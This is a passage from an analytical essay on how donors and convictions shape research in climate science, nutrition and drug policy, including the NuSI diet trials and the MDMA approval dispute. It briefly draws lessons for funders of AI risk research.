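In 2010 a bill to cap American emissions and let companies trade permits failed in the Senate, and many environmentalists blamed their opponents' spending. Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher then at American University, disagreed. His report *Climate Shift* estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, compared with $259 million for opposing think tanks, advocacy groups and industry associations (Nisbet (2011)). Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado who had reviewed the report, saw "two Goliaths slugging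 it out" rather than the David and Goliath others saw (Pielke (2011)).

Brulle had also agreed to review Nisbet's figures, but withdrew his name. He then helped with a critical reanalysis that Grist (2011), an environmental news site, published within days of the report. One problem was that tax returns don't show how much a conservation group spends on climate, so Nisbet assumed 10 percent for the largest ones. For the wildlife charity WWF, that meant about $22 million. Thomas Webler, a social scientist, checked WWF's tax return and found only about $20 million left for public education on all subjects.

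Nisbet's lobbying figures were worse. He credited supporters of the bill with $229 million and opponents with $272 million. All but about $13 million of the supporters' total came from companies such as General Electric and BP that had publicly backed the bill, and he counted all their lobbying spending, on any issue. He warned that the totals were not spending on the bill itself, but the comparison made the two sides look nearly equal.

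Grist's preferred figures were $175 million for the oil and gas industry and $22.4 million for environmental groups, a ratio of almost 8 to 1. This comparison repeats part of Nisbet's mistake, because oil companies also lobby about taxes and drilling, and some of them officially supported the bill. The reanalysis also relied on new figures from the Center for American Progress Action Fund, which was not neutral about the bill.

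Nisbet's own figures support his critics on the money that could most directly affect Congress. Opponents spent $167 million on advertising, and environmental groups spent $48 million. American tax law let opponents put about two-thirds of their climate spending into lobbying and mobilising voters without limit, compared with 19 percent for environmental groups. Those shares of his totals come to $173 million for opponents and $75 million for environmental groups.

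The Capital Research Center, a conservative group, said Nisbet had used a "crude, Brulle-style methodology". It had a point, because Nisbet's figure of $1.7 billion for the environmental groups' revenue includes money for buying nature reserves, just as Brulle's $900 million includes money for think tanks' work on taxes. A reader who rejects one total for this reason should also reject the other.

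Nisbet's later work is more useful because he asked what the donors paid for. Nisbet (2018) found that American foundations had mostly treated climate change as a pollution problem, to be solved by pricing carbon and shifting markets towards renewable energy and efficiency. Gunther (2018) reports in *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change* that Nisbet examined 2,509 grants made by 19 large foundations between 2011 and 2015. None was for promoting nuclear energy or making it cheaper. About a quarter of the money went to renewables and efficiency and 27 percent to communication and mobilisation, while research on energy and carbon capture got less than $2 million in five years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent*.

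The foundations didn't need to dispute any climate finding to have this effect. They chose which remedies environmental groups would have the staff to study and promote, much as a funder in Holman and Bruner's model chooses which methods spread. Their influence has probably grown since. In 2018, 29 foundations promised $4 billion over five years, according to *Sciences, Publics, Politics* in Issues in Science and Technology. The foundations' neglect could not shut down nuclear research, though, because governments and energy companies also pay for it. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, a donor on the environmental side, helped pay for both of Nisbet's studies, including $100,000 for the first.

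### The scenario dispute

Pielke has accused donors of distorting the science as well as the politics. His criticism centres on RCP8.5, one of four scenarios that climate modellers adopted around 2011. The number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. To reach it, the world would have to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, and temperatures would rise by nearly 5°C.

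In a 2020 column for Forbes, Pielke blamed two billionaires, Tom Steyer and Michael Bloomberg, for making this extreme future look normal. They had helped found the Risky Business project, whose 2014 report on what climate change would cost the United States treated RCP8.5 as the path the world was on. Researchers who worked on the report then published similar analyses in journals, and the government's National Climate Assessment drew on them. In 2021 Pielke and Justin Ritchie, an energy researcher, argued at greater length that climate science as a whole had misused such scenarios.

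The dates don't support the strongest version of the charge. The scientists who created RCP8.5 had already described it as a "business as usual" case in 2011, before the Risky Business project began. It was the only one of the four pathways without climate policies, so researchers who wanted to show what such policies could prevent had an obvious reason to choose it. The donors publicized the scenario and funded a set of alarming economic estimates based on it, but scientists would probably have used it anyway.

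Many climate scientists accepted part of the criticism. One was Zeke Hausfather, whose evaluation of old climate models supplied the 18 projections that Supran and colleagues compared with Exxon's. In 2020, he and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was misleading. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues countered that RCP8.5 had matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1 percent. Hausfather and Peters answered that fossil fuel emissions were likely to fall below the scenario in the coming decades.

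Defenders of RCP8.5 also pointed out that a high scenario helps researchers detect effects that natural variation would otherwise hide. And warming soils or forests could release more carbon than expected, so the atmosphere might approach RCP8.5's concentrations even if people burned much less coal. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. Scientists planning the next round of climate modelling have since proposed a lower top scenario. The correction took about a decade, and cheaper renewable energy contributed at least as much to it as argument did.

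### Berkeley Earth

A dispute about past temperatures ended faster. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the existing records, and in 2010 he set out to recalculate how much the land had warmed. Critics of those records had complained that growing cities heated nearby thermometers, that many weather stations were badly placed, and that scientists had selected and adjusted the data. The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation gave $150,000, about a quarter of the project's first budget.

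In October 2011 Muller's team, Berkeley Earth, announced that land temperatures had risen by about 1°C since the 1950s, close to what government and university scientists had already found. The following year Muller called himself a converted sceptic in the *New York Times* and wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause of the warming.

The Koch foundation had little opportunity to influence this result. The measurements came from tens of thousands of weather stations, some more than a century old, that other people had run for other reasons. Muller's team used nearly all the available stations, so nobody could accuse them of choosing convenient ones. They tested the objections, for instance by checking whether rural stations showed less warming than the full set, and found that cities made almost no difference to the global trend. They posted their data and code online. Most of their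 funding came from other donors with different outlooks and from a national laboratory.

Some sceptics had promised to accept the project's result. Anthony Watts, who ran a popular blog critical of climate science, wrote in March 2011 that he would do so even if it proved him wrong. When it did, he objected to the methods and to the release of the papers before peer review. The result changed Muller's mind and deprived critics of an argument, but it did not end organised opposition to climate policy.

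Muller's claim about the cause of the warming was also less secure than his claim about the amount. He relied mainly on how closely the temperature curve followed carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked with the team, publicly called this too simple. Other research provides stronger evidence for the human role. For example, measurements show that the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which a brighter sun would not cause.

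### The 2025 report

Curry and four other researchers later wrote a review of climate science for the US Energy Department, published on 29 July 2025. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, a former head of a fracking company, had chosen the five, who were all known for disputing mainstream views. On the same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited their work in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars.

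A government that wanted to change a policy paid for this work, so in the terms used for tobacco it was funded advocacy, although its message was doubt and oil companies stood to gain from it. The five accepted that the world is warming and that carbon dioxide contributes. They argued that climate models exaggerate the warming, that American records show no long-term trend in most kinds of extreme weather, and that the economic damage would be smaller than people commonly believe. They also cited the misuse of RCP8.5 as an argument against mainstream research.

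Two of the five, John Christy and Roy Spencer, knew first-hand that measurements can show a scientist to be wrong. Their satellite temperature record showed little or no warming in the 1990s, until other researchers found errors, such as a failure to allow for the satellites' gradual loss of height. Their corrected record shows clear warming.

More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers, answered in early September with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the five of choosing evidence selectively and misrepresenting other people's research. Hausfather, for example, complained that the report used one figure from the supplement to his evaluation of old climate models to suggest that models run too hot, and ignored his main finding that most had performed well. If he is right, this is a very simple case of selective sharing. Later that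 month the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had strengthened.

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had meanwhile sued over how Wright set up the panel. He dissolved it in September, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees. The EPA still repealed the finding in February, relying mainly on legal arguments. The scientists' rapid response didn't prevent the repeal, though it may have made the science harder to use as a justification.

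### Temperatures, damages and forecasts

Governments paid for most of the weather stations, satellites and basic research that established that the planet is warming. Neither oil companies nor environmental foundations could have paid for a different result, because several groups in different countries kept their own temperature records.

No instrument can measure the economic damage in the same way. When American officials weigh the benefits of a regulation, they use an estimate of the harm from each extra ton of carbon dioxide. The first Trump administration put it at no more than about $7. The Biden administration began with $51 and raised it to $190 in 2023. Most of the difference came from decisions about whether to count harm outside the United States and how much weight to give harm to people in the future.

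Climate research can contain serious errors even when its sponsor has no interest in the result. In 2024 economists and climate scientists at a publicly funded institute in Potsdam published a paper in *Nature* that projected the economic losses from warming. Other researchers found that leaving out the data for one country, Uzbekistan, cut the projected loss for 2100 from about 62 percent of world income to 23 percent. The journal retracted the paper in December 2025. The critics could find the error because the data were public, but they still didn't know how large the losses will be.

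Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are much more like these damage estimates, or like RCP8.5, than like a temperature record. Researchers can measure what an AI system does today, and others with access to the system can repeat the test. But the chance of a disaster decades from now depends on systems nobody has built yet and on what governments and companies do in the meantime.

A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. Emissions have fallen short of what many people feared partly because governments subsidised solar power and adopted climate policies, so today's lower forecasts don't prove that the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 was unrealistic for a world without those measures. If AI companies slow down after being warned and no catastrophe follows, both those who gave the warnings and those who dismissed them will be able to say they were right.

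## Nutrition research paid for by people with convictions

The environmental foundations had no oil business to protect, and most AI safety donors say they want to prevent a disaster. Nutrition research allows a partial check on whether such money distorts research less than a company's does. Many of the people who fund nutrition studies or carry them out have strong beliefs about sugar, meat or carbohydrates, and an experiment can sometimes prove them wrong.

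### White hat bias

In *White Hat Bias*, Cope and Allison (2009) used the term for a distortion of evidence "in the service of what may be perceived to be righteous ends". The name refers to the white hats that heroes tended to wear in old Westerns. They looked for this bias in how later papers cited two experiments that tried to get young people to drink less soda. Both experiments had mixed results. In the first, from 2004, English schoolchildren who were taught to avoid fizzy drinks were less likely than other children to become overweight, but the two groups' average body mass index did not differ significantly, so an author citing the experiment could mention either result.

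Cope and Allison reviewed 165 papers that cited the 2004 experiment and 41 that cited the second, from 2006, according to FoodNavigator's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009). They judged that 84.3 percent of the descriptions of the first experiment, and 66.7 percent for the second, exaggerated the case against sugary drinks. The economist Jayson Lusk quotes the other results in *Do Scientists Mislead?* Only 12.7 and 33 percent were accurate. Four papers, or 3.5 percent, played down the first experiment's results, and none played down the second's. (Four is 3.5 percent of about 115, so the percentages seem to leave out some of the 165 papers.)

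Careless authors would make mistakes in both directions, so a ratio of 24 to 1 needs another explanation. The cause may be righteousness, or scientists in general may prefer to report that something has an effect. Cope and Allison did not measure what the citing authors believed. They found a similar pattern in papers on breastfeeding as a protection against obesity, but there too the authors exaggerated an effect, so that result fits either explanation. A better test would use a subject on which the righteous conclusion is that there is no effect, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

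Both researchers disclosed money from food and drink companies, among many other sources, and Cope had just taken a job with a maker of soy ingredients. Allison told FoodNavigator that his industry contacts had not prompted the research. Anyone can repeat the count from the citing papers, so these ties matter most for the choice of the two experiments and for borderline judgments about what is misleading.

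A rival group later tested whether companies or their critics had distorted the research on sugary drinks. In *Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research*, Litman, Gortmaker and colleagues (2018) found that 82 percent of independent articles reported harm, compared with 7 percent of industry-related ones. Because most experts now agree that the drinks are harmful, the group concluded that the industry-related articles were wrong. But if white hat bias had affected the independent articles, it could also have affected the consensus based on them. Cara Ebbeling, a member of the group, had led the 2006 experiment that, according to Cope and Allison, others had misdescribed.

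Experiments are a better way to break this circle. In 2012 Janne de Ruyter and colleagues in Amsterdam reported a trial in which children drank either sugary or sugar-free drinks without knowing which. The children who got the sugar gained more weight. Critics of soda therefore seem to have been right about the drinks, even if many had exaggerated the earlier evidence.

### The Nutrition Science Initiative

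Researchers can be accused of white hat bias whoever pays them, but at the Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI), a believer controlled the research money. Its co-founder Gary Taubes, a science journalist, had argued for years that carbohydrates make people fat. Most researchers think that people gain weight because they eat more calories than they use, whatever the food. Taubes's hypothesis is that carbohydrates raise the hormone insulin, which drives energy into fat tissue. As Hall (2019) explains in *Mystery or method?*, this predicts that people who replace carbohydrate with fat, but eat the same number of calories, should burn more energy.

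John Arnold, a former natural gas trader, contacted the journalist Gary Taubes after hearing him on the radio, according to Scientific American's *Journalist Gary Taubes Raises Bucks to Disprove His Diet Theory*. Taubes and the physician Peter Attia launched the Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI) in 2012. The foundation run by Arnold and his wife gave it $4.7 million that year and promised another $35.5 million in 2013, according to WIRED's *The Struggles of a $40 Million Nutrition Science Crusade*. Stephan Guyenet, an obesity researcher who disagrees with Taubes, recalls in *Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI) in retrospect* that NuSI's staff expected the experiments to vindicate their favourite theory.

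NuSI nevertheless recruited Kevin Hall of the National Institutes of Health, whose mathematical models predicted that cutting carbohydrates would have little effect on how much energy people burn. His contract gave NuSI no control over the study's published conclusions.

Hall and his colleagues kept 17 overweight or obese men in research wards for eight weeks. The men got 50 percent of their energy from carbohydrates for the first four weeks and 5 percent for the next four, according to *Effects of ketone bodies on energy expenditure, substrate utilization, and energy intake*. Calories and protein stayed the same. Each week the men spent two days in sealed chambers that measured how much energy they used. They burned more after the switch, but the increase was temporary. *The Effects of Ketogenic Diet on Insulin Sensitivity and Weight Loss* puts it at only about 100 kilocalories a day, roughly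 the energy in a banana.

When the results came out in 2016, Hall said that this study and an earlier one of his "basically falsify" the hypothesis. Taubes called the study a failure. The men had lost weight on the first diet, before they gave up carbohydrates, so the comparison had no stable starting point. The study also had no control group, and every man ate the two diets in the same order. These are real weaknesses, and "falsify" is a strong word for a study of 17 men. But NuSI had attended quarterly meetings to settle the design, and its extensive criticism began after it saw the data.

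A second measurement was more favorable to Taubes's side. The men had drunk water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and the researchers estimated their energy use over two weeks from how quickly these left the body. This method showed a larger increase than the chambers did. *Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet* (Friedman and Appel, 2019) used the study's public data to examine whether confinement in the chambers had affected the estimate. Mark Friedman worked for NuSI. Hall defended his interpretation in the same journal on the same day.

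NuSI's largest study, a Stanford trial called DIETFITS, avoided the worst of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 609 overweight adults to a healthy low-fat diet or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet for a year. The low-fat group lost 5.3 kilograms on average and the low-carbohydrate group lost 6.0, according to *Beyond Calories*. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.2 kilograms in favour of the low-fat diet to 1.6 in favour of the low-carbohydrate diet, so a large average advantage for either is unlikely. Participants' insulin secretion did not predict which diet would help them lose more weight.

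*Should carbohydrate-modified diets be the first option for weight loss* notes that both groups in the trial cut down on foods that raise blood sugar quickly, and that cutting added sugar strongly predicted weight loss. A supporter of Taubes could still say that the trial had compared two diets that were both low in sugar. But the researchers had not randomly assigned anyone to cut more sugar, and the people who did may simply have followed their diet more carefully.

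A third NuSI trial favoured the hypothesis. In late 2018 Ebbeling, David Ludwig of Harvard and their colleagues reported that adults who had lost weight burned roughly 200 more kilocalories a day on a low-carbohydrate diet than on a high-carbohydrate one. Hall disputed their analysis. Ludwig, a leading supporter of the hypothesis, and Hall, a leading sceptic, had each found roughly what he expected. Their studies differed in size, design and method, so this may be a coincidence. It could also mean that researchers' beliefs affect results even when the funder does not interfere.

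Hall could publish an unwelcome result because his contract protected him and he did not want to rescue the hypothesis. Because the data were public, NuSI could dispute his interpretation but not conceal the measurements. DIETFITS depended even less on goodwill, since its main result was a change in body weight.

The contract did not protect the planned follow-up work. In 2015 Hall's group asked NuSI to restore the researchers' academic freedom, which Taubes says was never threatened. Hall left in January 2016, and later that year the Arnold Foundation declined to fund the larger second phase. It ended its support for NuSI about $14 million short of what it had promised and did not explain why. The foundation then invited proposals from anyone, some of which Taubes helped review, and gave Ludwig $12 million to do the study Hall's group was meant to do. Arnold may simply have wanted a better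 test, but he had also moved his money from a sceptic to a supporter.

### Red meat

In 2019 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published five reviews of the evidence on red meat, along with a guideline suggesting that adults need not eat less of it. The 14-member panel called its recommendation weak and the evidence uncertain, and three members dissented. About a dozen randomised trials with 54,000 participants showed no significant link between meat and heart disease, diabetes or cancer. Studies that followed millions of people without assigning them a diet showed a very small benefit from eating three fewer servings a week.

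Opponents tried to stop publication. Rubin (2020), in *Backlash Over Meat Dietary Recommendations Raises Questions About Corporate Ties*, reports that the journal's editor, Christine Laine, received about 2,000 emails in half an hour, most with the same text. Before the papers appeared, David Katz, who heads the nonprofit True Health Initiative, and 11 of its members asked her to retract them. One of the 11 had co-authored one of the reviews. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, an allied group that promotes plant-based diets, later asked Philadelphia's district attorney to investigate the publication as possible reckless endangerment.

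The guideline's lead author, Bradley Johnston, had declared no conflicts of interest. Reporters found that the International Life Sciences Institute, a group funded mainly by food and agriculture companies, had earlier given him a grant for a review of advice on sugar. The journal required disclosure only for the past three years, which excluded that grant, but he had also left out a more recent one from Texas A&M AgriLife, a university agency that gets about 1.5 percent of its money from the beef industry. The journal published a correction. Johnston said he had never had ties with the beef industry.

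His critics also had ties to the food industry. Katz and Frank Hu, a Harvard nutrition researcher who signed the letter, had received money from the California Walnut Commission, and the True Health Initiative listed a maker of meat substitutes as a partner. Katz called this a "confluence of interest", because nobody had paid him to say anything he did not believe. According to Rubin, Katz's two largest sources of grants were Hershey ($731,000) and an egg industry group ($662,000), and neither has an obvious connection with the case against beef.

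Much of the quarrel was about method. Johnston's group used GRADE, a standard system for rating medical evidence that ranks randomised trials highest, and Johnston had already used it to rate the evidence behind advice on sugar as weak. A food company can just fund someone whose method often has that result, as the drug companies funded Morganroth, and does not need to corrupt him. Katz and his allies had designed a rating tool that gives trials less weight, arguing that researchers cannot assign people to diets for decades. Each side's choice of method did much to determine its conclusion, and a list of payments would not show which side had chosen well.

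Belief and money were just as hard to separate in 2026, when new American dietary guidelines emphasized meat and dairy more than the government's scientific advisers had recommended. In DairyReporter's *Federal diet guidelines accused of bowing to Big Meat* (2026), a dietitian with the Physicians Committee blamed financial ties. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle noted that four of the nine people who wrote the research reviews had ties to meat and dairy groups. She could not tell whether the industry or the ideology of the officials in charge had more influence.

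### Are beliefs conflicts of interest?

In 2018, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher known for his work on unreliable studies, and John Trepanowski proposed that nutrition researchers should disclose their advocacy and any diet they follow strictly, if it is relevant to an article. They argued that a researcher's opinions can easily influence the conclusions, because most single foods have tiny effects and most of the evidence is observational. Sharma's *Conflict Disclosures In Nutrition Research* quotes their warning that nonprofits also have a financial interest in attention, because many need donors to stay solvent.

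Jones and Carlberg (2018), in *Are disclosures in nutrition research really any different?*, replied that nobody suspects an exercise scientist of bias for cycling to work. They also pointed out that a foundation linked to a brand of food supplements had helped to endow Ioannidis's professorship. This second point fits poorly with their attempt to play down the special dangers of bias in their field.

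*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) had already made a more careful case against treating beliefs as conflicts, using three tests. First, a person can remove a conflict of interest, at least in theory, by selling shares for example, but cannot remove their training. Second, a conflict pushes in a predictable direction, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side. Third, a sponsor can influence a whole literature, while one person's beliefs have a limited reach. Bero and Grundy also warn that excluding people for their opinions can help companies. They cite a study of expert committees at the American drug regulator, in which every exclusion for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry.

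Nestle (2023), in *Industry-funded research #4*, similarly distinguishes beliefs, which every researcher has, from company money, which researchers choose to take. This is a good reason not to treat a researcher's vegan diet like a payment from a soda company. It is less convincing on whether beliefs bias research in a predictable direction, since we can easily guess which way a committed vegan would lean on red meat.

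The dispute is mostly about researchers who hold beliefs without being paid for them and researchers paid by companies. Money from a donor with a cause fits neither case. Arnold's grants to NuSI arguably meet all three of Bero and Grundy's tests. A researcher could have refused the money, anyone could guess which result NuSI hoped for, and $40 million was enough to influence much of the research on the question. By the same reasoning, a grant from a donor who fears AI is a conflict of interest even if the donor gains nothing from the result, but the recipient's own fear of AI is not.

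### What donors to AI risk writing could copy

A donor that pays for AI risk writing could easily offer grantees a contract like Hall's, which gives the donor no control over what they publish. It could also fund researchers who expect to find little danger, and require everyone to release their data. If the donor believes that a certain kind of training teaches AI systems to hide their mistakes, it could pay a sceptical laboratory to test this and ask both sides to write down beforehand which result would count against their view. Writing this down might have spared Taubes and Hall some of their quarrel. The donor could also let an outsider decide on the next grant, since Hall's contract did not help him once funding for the second phase was in doubt.

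These safeguards would work for questions about existing AI systems, but there is no trial like DIETFITS for a forecast of catastrophe. If today's systems pass a test, a worried donor can reply that the danger will come from more capable ones. That may be true, but nobody can yet check it. Taubes may also have been right that the men's weight loss spoiled the ward study, but another team could check his objection by repeating the study with men whose weight was stable.

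## Drug policy research paid for by reformers and opponents

Arnold wanted to settle a scientific dispute about diet, but people who pay for drug research often also want to change the law or keep it as it is. Some campaign for legal cannabis or psychedelic therapy, and some sell the product. The largest funder of cannabis research has been a government that bans the drug.

### Cannabis grants

In 2020 the journal *Science* reported on a database of cannabis research grants compiled by Jim Hudson, a consultant to medical charities and government agencies. The database covered 3,269 grants from more than 50 funders in the United States, Canada and Britain (Lennon, *Research Funding in US Focuses on Harms of Cannabis*, 2020). The grants totaled $1.56 billion between 2000 and 2018, and about half of the money went to research on the possible harms of recreational use. Just over $1 billion came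 from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), which spent far more on research into misuse and its effects than on research into cannabis as a treatment (Live Science, *Cannabis research database shows how U.S. funding focuses on harms*, 2020).

NIDA's job is to study drug abuse, so this imbalance could arise without anyone there slanting a study. The government also controlled the supply of cannabis for research. Filter's *Follow the Money* describes how researchers had to get it from the University of Mississippi, the only licensed grower, and how complaints about quality led to years of legal challenges. Total American funding for cannabis research rose from about $30 million in 2000 to $143 million in 2018, but therapeutic research grew more slowly than research on harms (BeyondTHC's *Most NIDA funded MJ research looked for harm*).

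These sums don't show that the findings were wrong. In 2017 the National Academies reviewed the research and found substantial evidence that cannabis relieves chronic pain in adults, and substantial evidence linking it to schizophrenia. The reviewers recognised a benefit even though the funder had mostly paid for research on harm, but they might have known more about doses and long-term use if there had been more therapeutic research.

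Reformers put most of their money into changing the law. George Soros and the insurance executive Peter Lewis were for many years the best-known donors to legalisation campaigns. Insys, a drug company with its own synthetic version of the active ingredient in cannabis, gave $500,000 to defeat a legalisation measure in Arizona in 2016. Private donors have also funded research. Charles Broderick, an early investor in Canadian cannabis companies, gave Harvard and MIT $9 million in 2019 to study how cannabis affects the brain, but that is less than 1 percent of what the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) had spent.

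### A campaign that ran its own drug trials

Rick Doblin founded the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) in 1986 in response to the American ban on MDMA (ecstasy). He hoped to make the drug a legal medicine. MAPS (2026) says it used donations to fund research on MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder from the early 1990s until 2022. It also created a company, later named Lykos Therapeutics, to sell the drug. MAPS therefore campaigned for the drug, paid for the trials and stood to gain a product from them.

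In two large trials, people with PTSD had three sessions with either MDMA or an inactive placebo, and everyone received the same psychotherapy. Assessors who did not know who had taken which scored the symptoms on an 80-point scale. *MDMA-assisted therapy for severe PTSD* reported that in the first trial, of 90 people, scores fell by an average of 24.4 points with MDMA and 13.9 with the placebo. *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD* (Mitchell, Ot’alora G. and colleagues, 2023) reported average falls of 23.7 and 14.8 points in the second trial, of 104 people. By the end of that trial, 71 percent of the MDMA group no longer met the definition of PTSD, compared with 48 percent of the placebo group. The second paper's authors included Doblin and employees of MAPS and its company.

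Of the 96 participants who answered a survey at the end of the second trial, 82 correctly guessed which treatment they had received, including 49 of the 52 who had taken MDMA. The assessors did not know the assignments, but they had to rely on what participants told them, and someone who knows they have taken a promising drug may expect to improve and describe their symptoms more hopefully. Some of the correct guesses may also have come from the treatment working, since most of the MDMA group said they could tell from a positive mental or emotional effect.

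The FDA (2024), the American drug regulator, told its outside advisers in a briefing document that such trials are "nearly impossible to blind". The placebo group also improved, so disappointment did not seem to have made its members worse, but the agency could not say how much expectation had added to the improvement with MDMA. The agency had accepted this weakness in advance. It and the developers had considered comparing the usual dose with a low one, until the developers reported that low doses had made some people in earlier studies more anxious.

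### The regulator refuses

The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 2 in June 2024 that the data did not show MDMA-assisted therapy worked, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks (AJMC's *MDMA-Assisted Therapy Receives a Complete Response Letter From the FDA* (2024)). The agency refused approval in August, giving three main reasons in a letter to the company that it published a year later (FDA, 2025).

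One problem was that staff had not recorded some of the drug's effects. The second trial's protocol told them to report any medical event, but the sponsor's training materials told them to leave out "positive or favorable effects". Even pleasant effects such as euphoria can help a regulator judge how likely people are to abuse a drug, or how long patients are unfit to go home. The FDA had specifically advised the company to record such effects. Inspectors also found other unreported adverse events at two or more sites, according to Psychedelic Alpha's *FDA Publishes Lykos Therapeutics’ MDMA Complete Response Letter (CRL)*.

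The FDA also objected that nobody had shown that the benefit lasted more than eight weeks after the final dose. The follow-up study consisted of one visit, six months to more than two years later, and many participants had tried other treatments in the meantime.

About 40 percent of the trial participants had taken MDMA before, compared with 16 to 21 percent of people with moderate or severe mental illness in the FDA's analysis of a national survey. People who had used MDMA before would recognise it more easily and might already believe in it. The FDA asked for a new trial and recommended an independent audit of the records, including recordings of the therapy sessions.

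Belief in the drug, rather than lying, seems to explain the missing reports of euphoria. Lykos told Psychedelic Alpha that it had understood adverse events to mean "untoward or unfavorable" ones. People who think the drug heals may see euphoria as part of the cure, while a sceptic would probably have recorded it. This only partly excuses the omission, because the FDA had warned the company and the agency's published guidance already named euphoria as something to look for.

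The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a nonprofit that assesses new treatments, heard a more serious charge in 2024, that some therapists had encouraged participants to give favourable reports and discouraged negative ones. It could not determine how often this had happened. Some researchers were certainly enthusiastic. A week after the refusal, AJMC (2024) quoted Scott Shannon, a trial investigator and co-author of the second paper, as calling the therapy "roughly 4 times as potent" as any existing medication for PTSD.

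BioSpace's *With Lykos MDMA Rejection Letter Out* reports that Doblin accused the FDA of "moving of the goal posts", and Reason's *Advocates of MDMA-Assisted Psychotherapy Complain That the FDA Moved the Goalposts* (2025) made a similar case. He had some reason to complain about blinding, since the agency had agreed to the placebo design and the protocols had allowed people who had used MDMA before to take part. His complaint is weaker on durability, because the FDA had raised doubts about the follow-up study in 2022. It is weakest on euphoria, where Doblin has since acknowledged that staff did not collect data on positive effects, though he maintains that they reported adverse events accurately.

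The journal *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers on earlier, smaller MDMA trials in the same month as the refusal. Its editors cited unethical conduct by researchers at a Canadian site. The authors had known about it but had not told the journal or removed that site's data, and they had not fully declared their competing interests. Lykos objected that a correction would have been enough. The two large trials were separate, but the retractions gave outsiders another reason to want the audit.

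By 2025 the company needed investors. The British financier and philanthropist Chris Hohn and the American investor Antonio Gracias led a $50 million rescue, and Lykos became Resilient Pharmaceuticals (Psychedelic Alpha's *Pα Psychedelic Bulletin 207*). MAPS no longer has an active role in developing the drug. Resilient reportedly applied again in August 2026 without a new large trial. In early October, *Q3 2026 Recap* (Derman, 2026) listed the application without mentioning a decision.

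Political support for psychedelic therapies had meanwhile grown. President Trump signed an executive order in April 2026 to speed them up, and the FDA was to give three developers vouchers for faster review, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive*. Resilient did not get one. The agency chose two psilocybin programmes and methylone, a different drug for PTSD. Psychedelic Alpha's *FDA Awards Priority Review Vouchers to Otsuka, Compass, and Usona* described the selection as surprising.

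### Donors in the room at Johns Hopkins

Private donors also helped revive research on psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. In 2019 a group of them gave Johns Hopkins University $17 million for a new centre under Roland Griffiths, the field's most prominent scientist. Matthew Johnson, a senior colleague, later complained to the university that Griffiths ran his psilocybin studies like a "new-age retreat center". The *New York Times* reported the complaint in March 2024, five months after Griffiths died.

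Part of the dispute was about a study in which clergy from several religions took psilocybin. When the paper finally came out in 2025, its authors reported that the university's ethics board had found that one of the study's funders had worked on it directly without the board's approval, and that the researchers had not properly disclosed the conflict of interest.

Nobody has shown that the funder changed any result. But the participants knew what they were taking, and the main results were their own ratings of how meaningful or sacred the experience was. A person who hopes to witness a revelation could unintentionally influence such ratings by talking to participants about what had happened.

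Other groups are now testing psilocybin as a treatment for depression. Compass Pathways, a company, reports success in two large trials. The Usona Institute, a nonprofit, completed its own application to the FDA by early November 2026, according to Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026). The two are treating somewhat different groups of patients, so their results won't allow a clean comparison of research done for profit with research done out of conviction, but both have to satisfy the same regulator.

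### Vaping and its rival payers

Cigarette companies, whose earlier campaign set the pattern for funded doubt, now sell e-cigarettes, and philanthropists fund much of the campaign against these products. *A conflict of interest is strongly associated with tobacco industry-favourable results* (Pisinger, Godtfredsen and Bender, 2019) compared studies with and without ties to industry. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* reports that 95.1 percent of the studies without a conflict of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7 percent of those funded by the tobacco industry. The odds of finding no harm were 91.5 times as high when authors had a moderate or strong conflict.

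That odds ratio is close to the one for reviews of passive smoking and just as imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.9 to 771.4. There were 94 studies, and 7.7 percent could be one study out of 13. But if 5 percent of the other studies found no harm, the bottom of the interval would still imply that about 36 percent of studies with a conflict did.

The comparison doesn't settle the main argument about vaping, because a study can find a potentially harmful effect even if vaping is much less dangerous than smoking. People in the field disagree mostly about *tobacco harm reduction*, the idea of moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products. *Scientific articles supporting tobacco harm reduction more likely to be industry funded* (Glantz, 2019) describes how Yogi Hendlin, Pam Ling and their colleagues reviewed 826 articles on this idea and found that 49 percent endorsed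 it. Industry-funded articles strongly favoured it, but the others were evenly divided, so an independent researcher who supports vaping for smokers is not unusual.

Financial ties also do not always point in the expected direction. *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* found that papers with ties to drug companies were 1.59 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions about e-cigarettes, and found no such link for other companies. Drug companies sell nicotine patches and gum, which compete with e-cigarettes, so one might have predicted the opposite. Perhaps researchers who help smokers quit tend both to work with drug companies and to welcome anything that might help.

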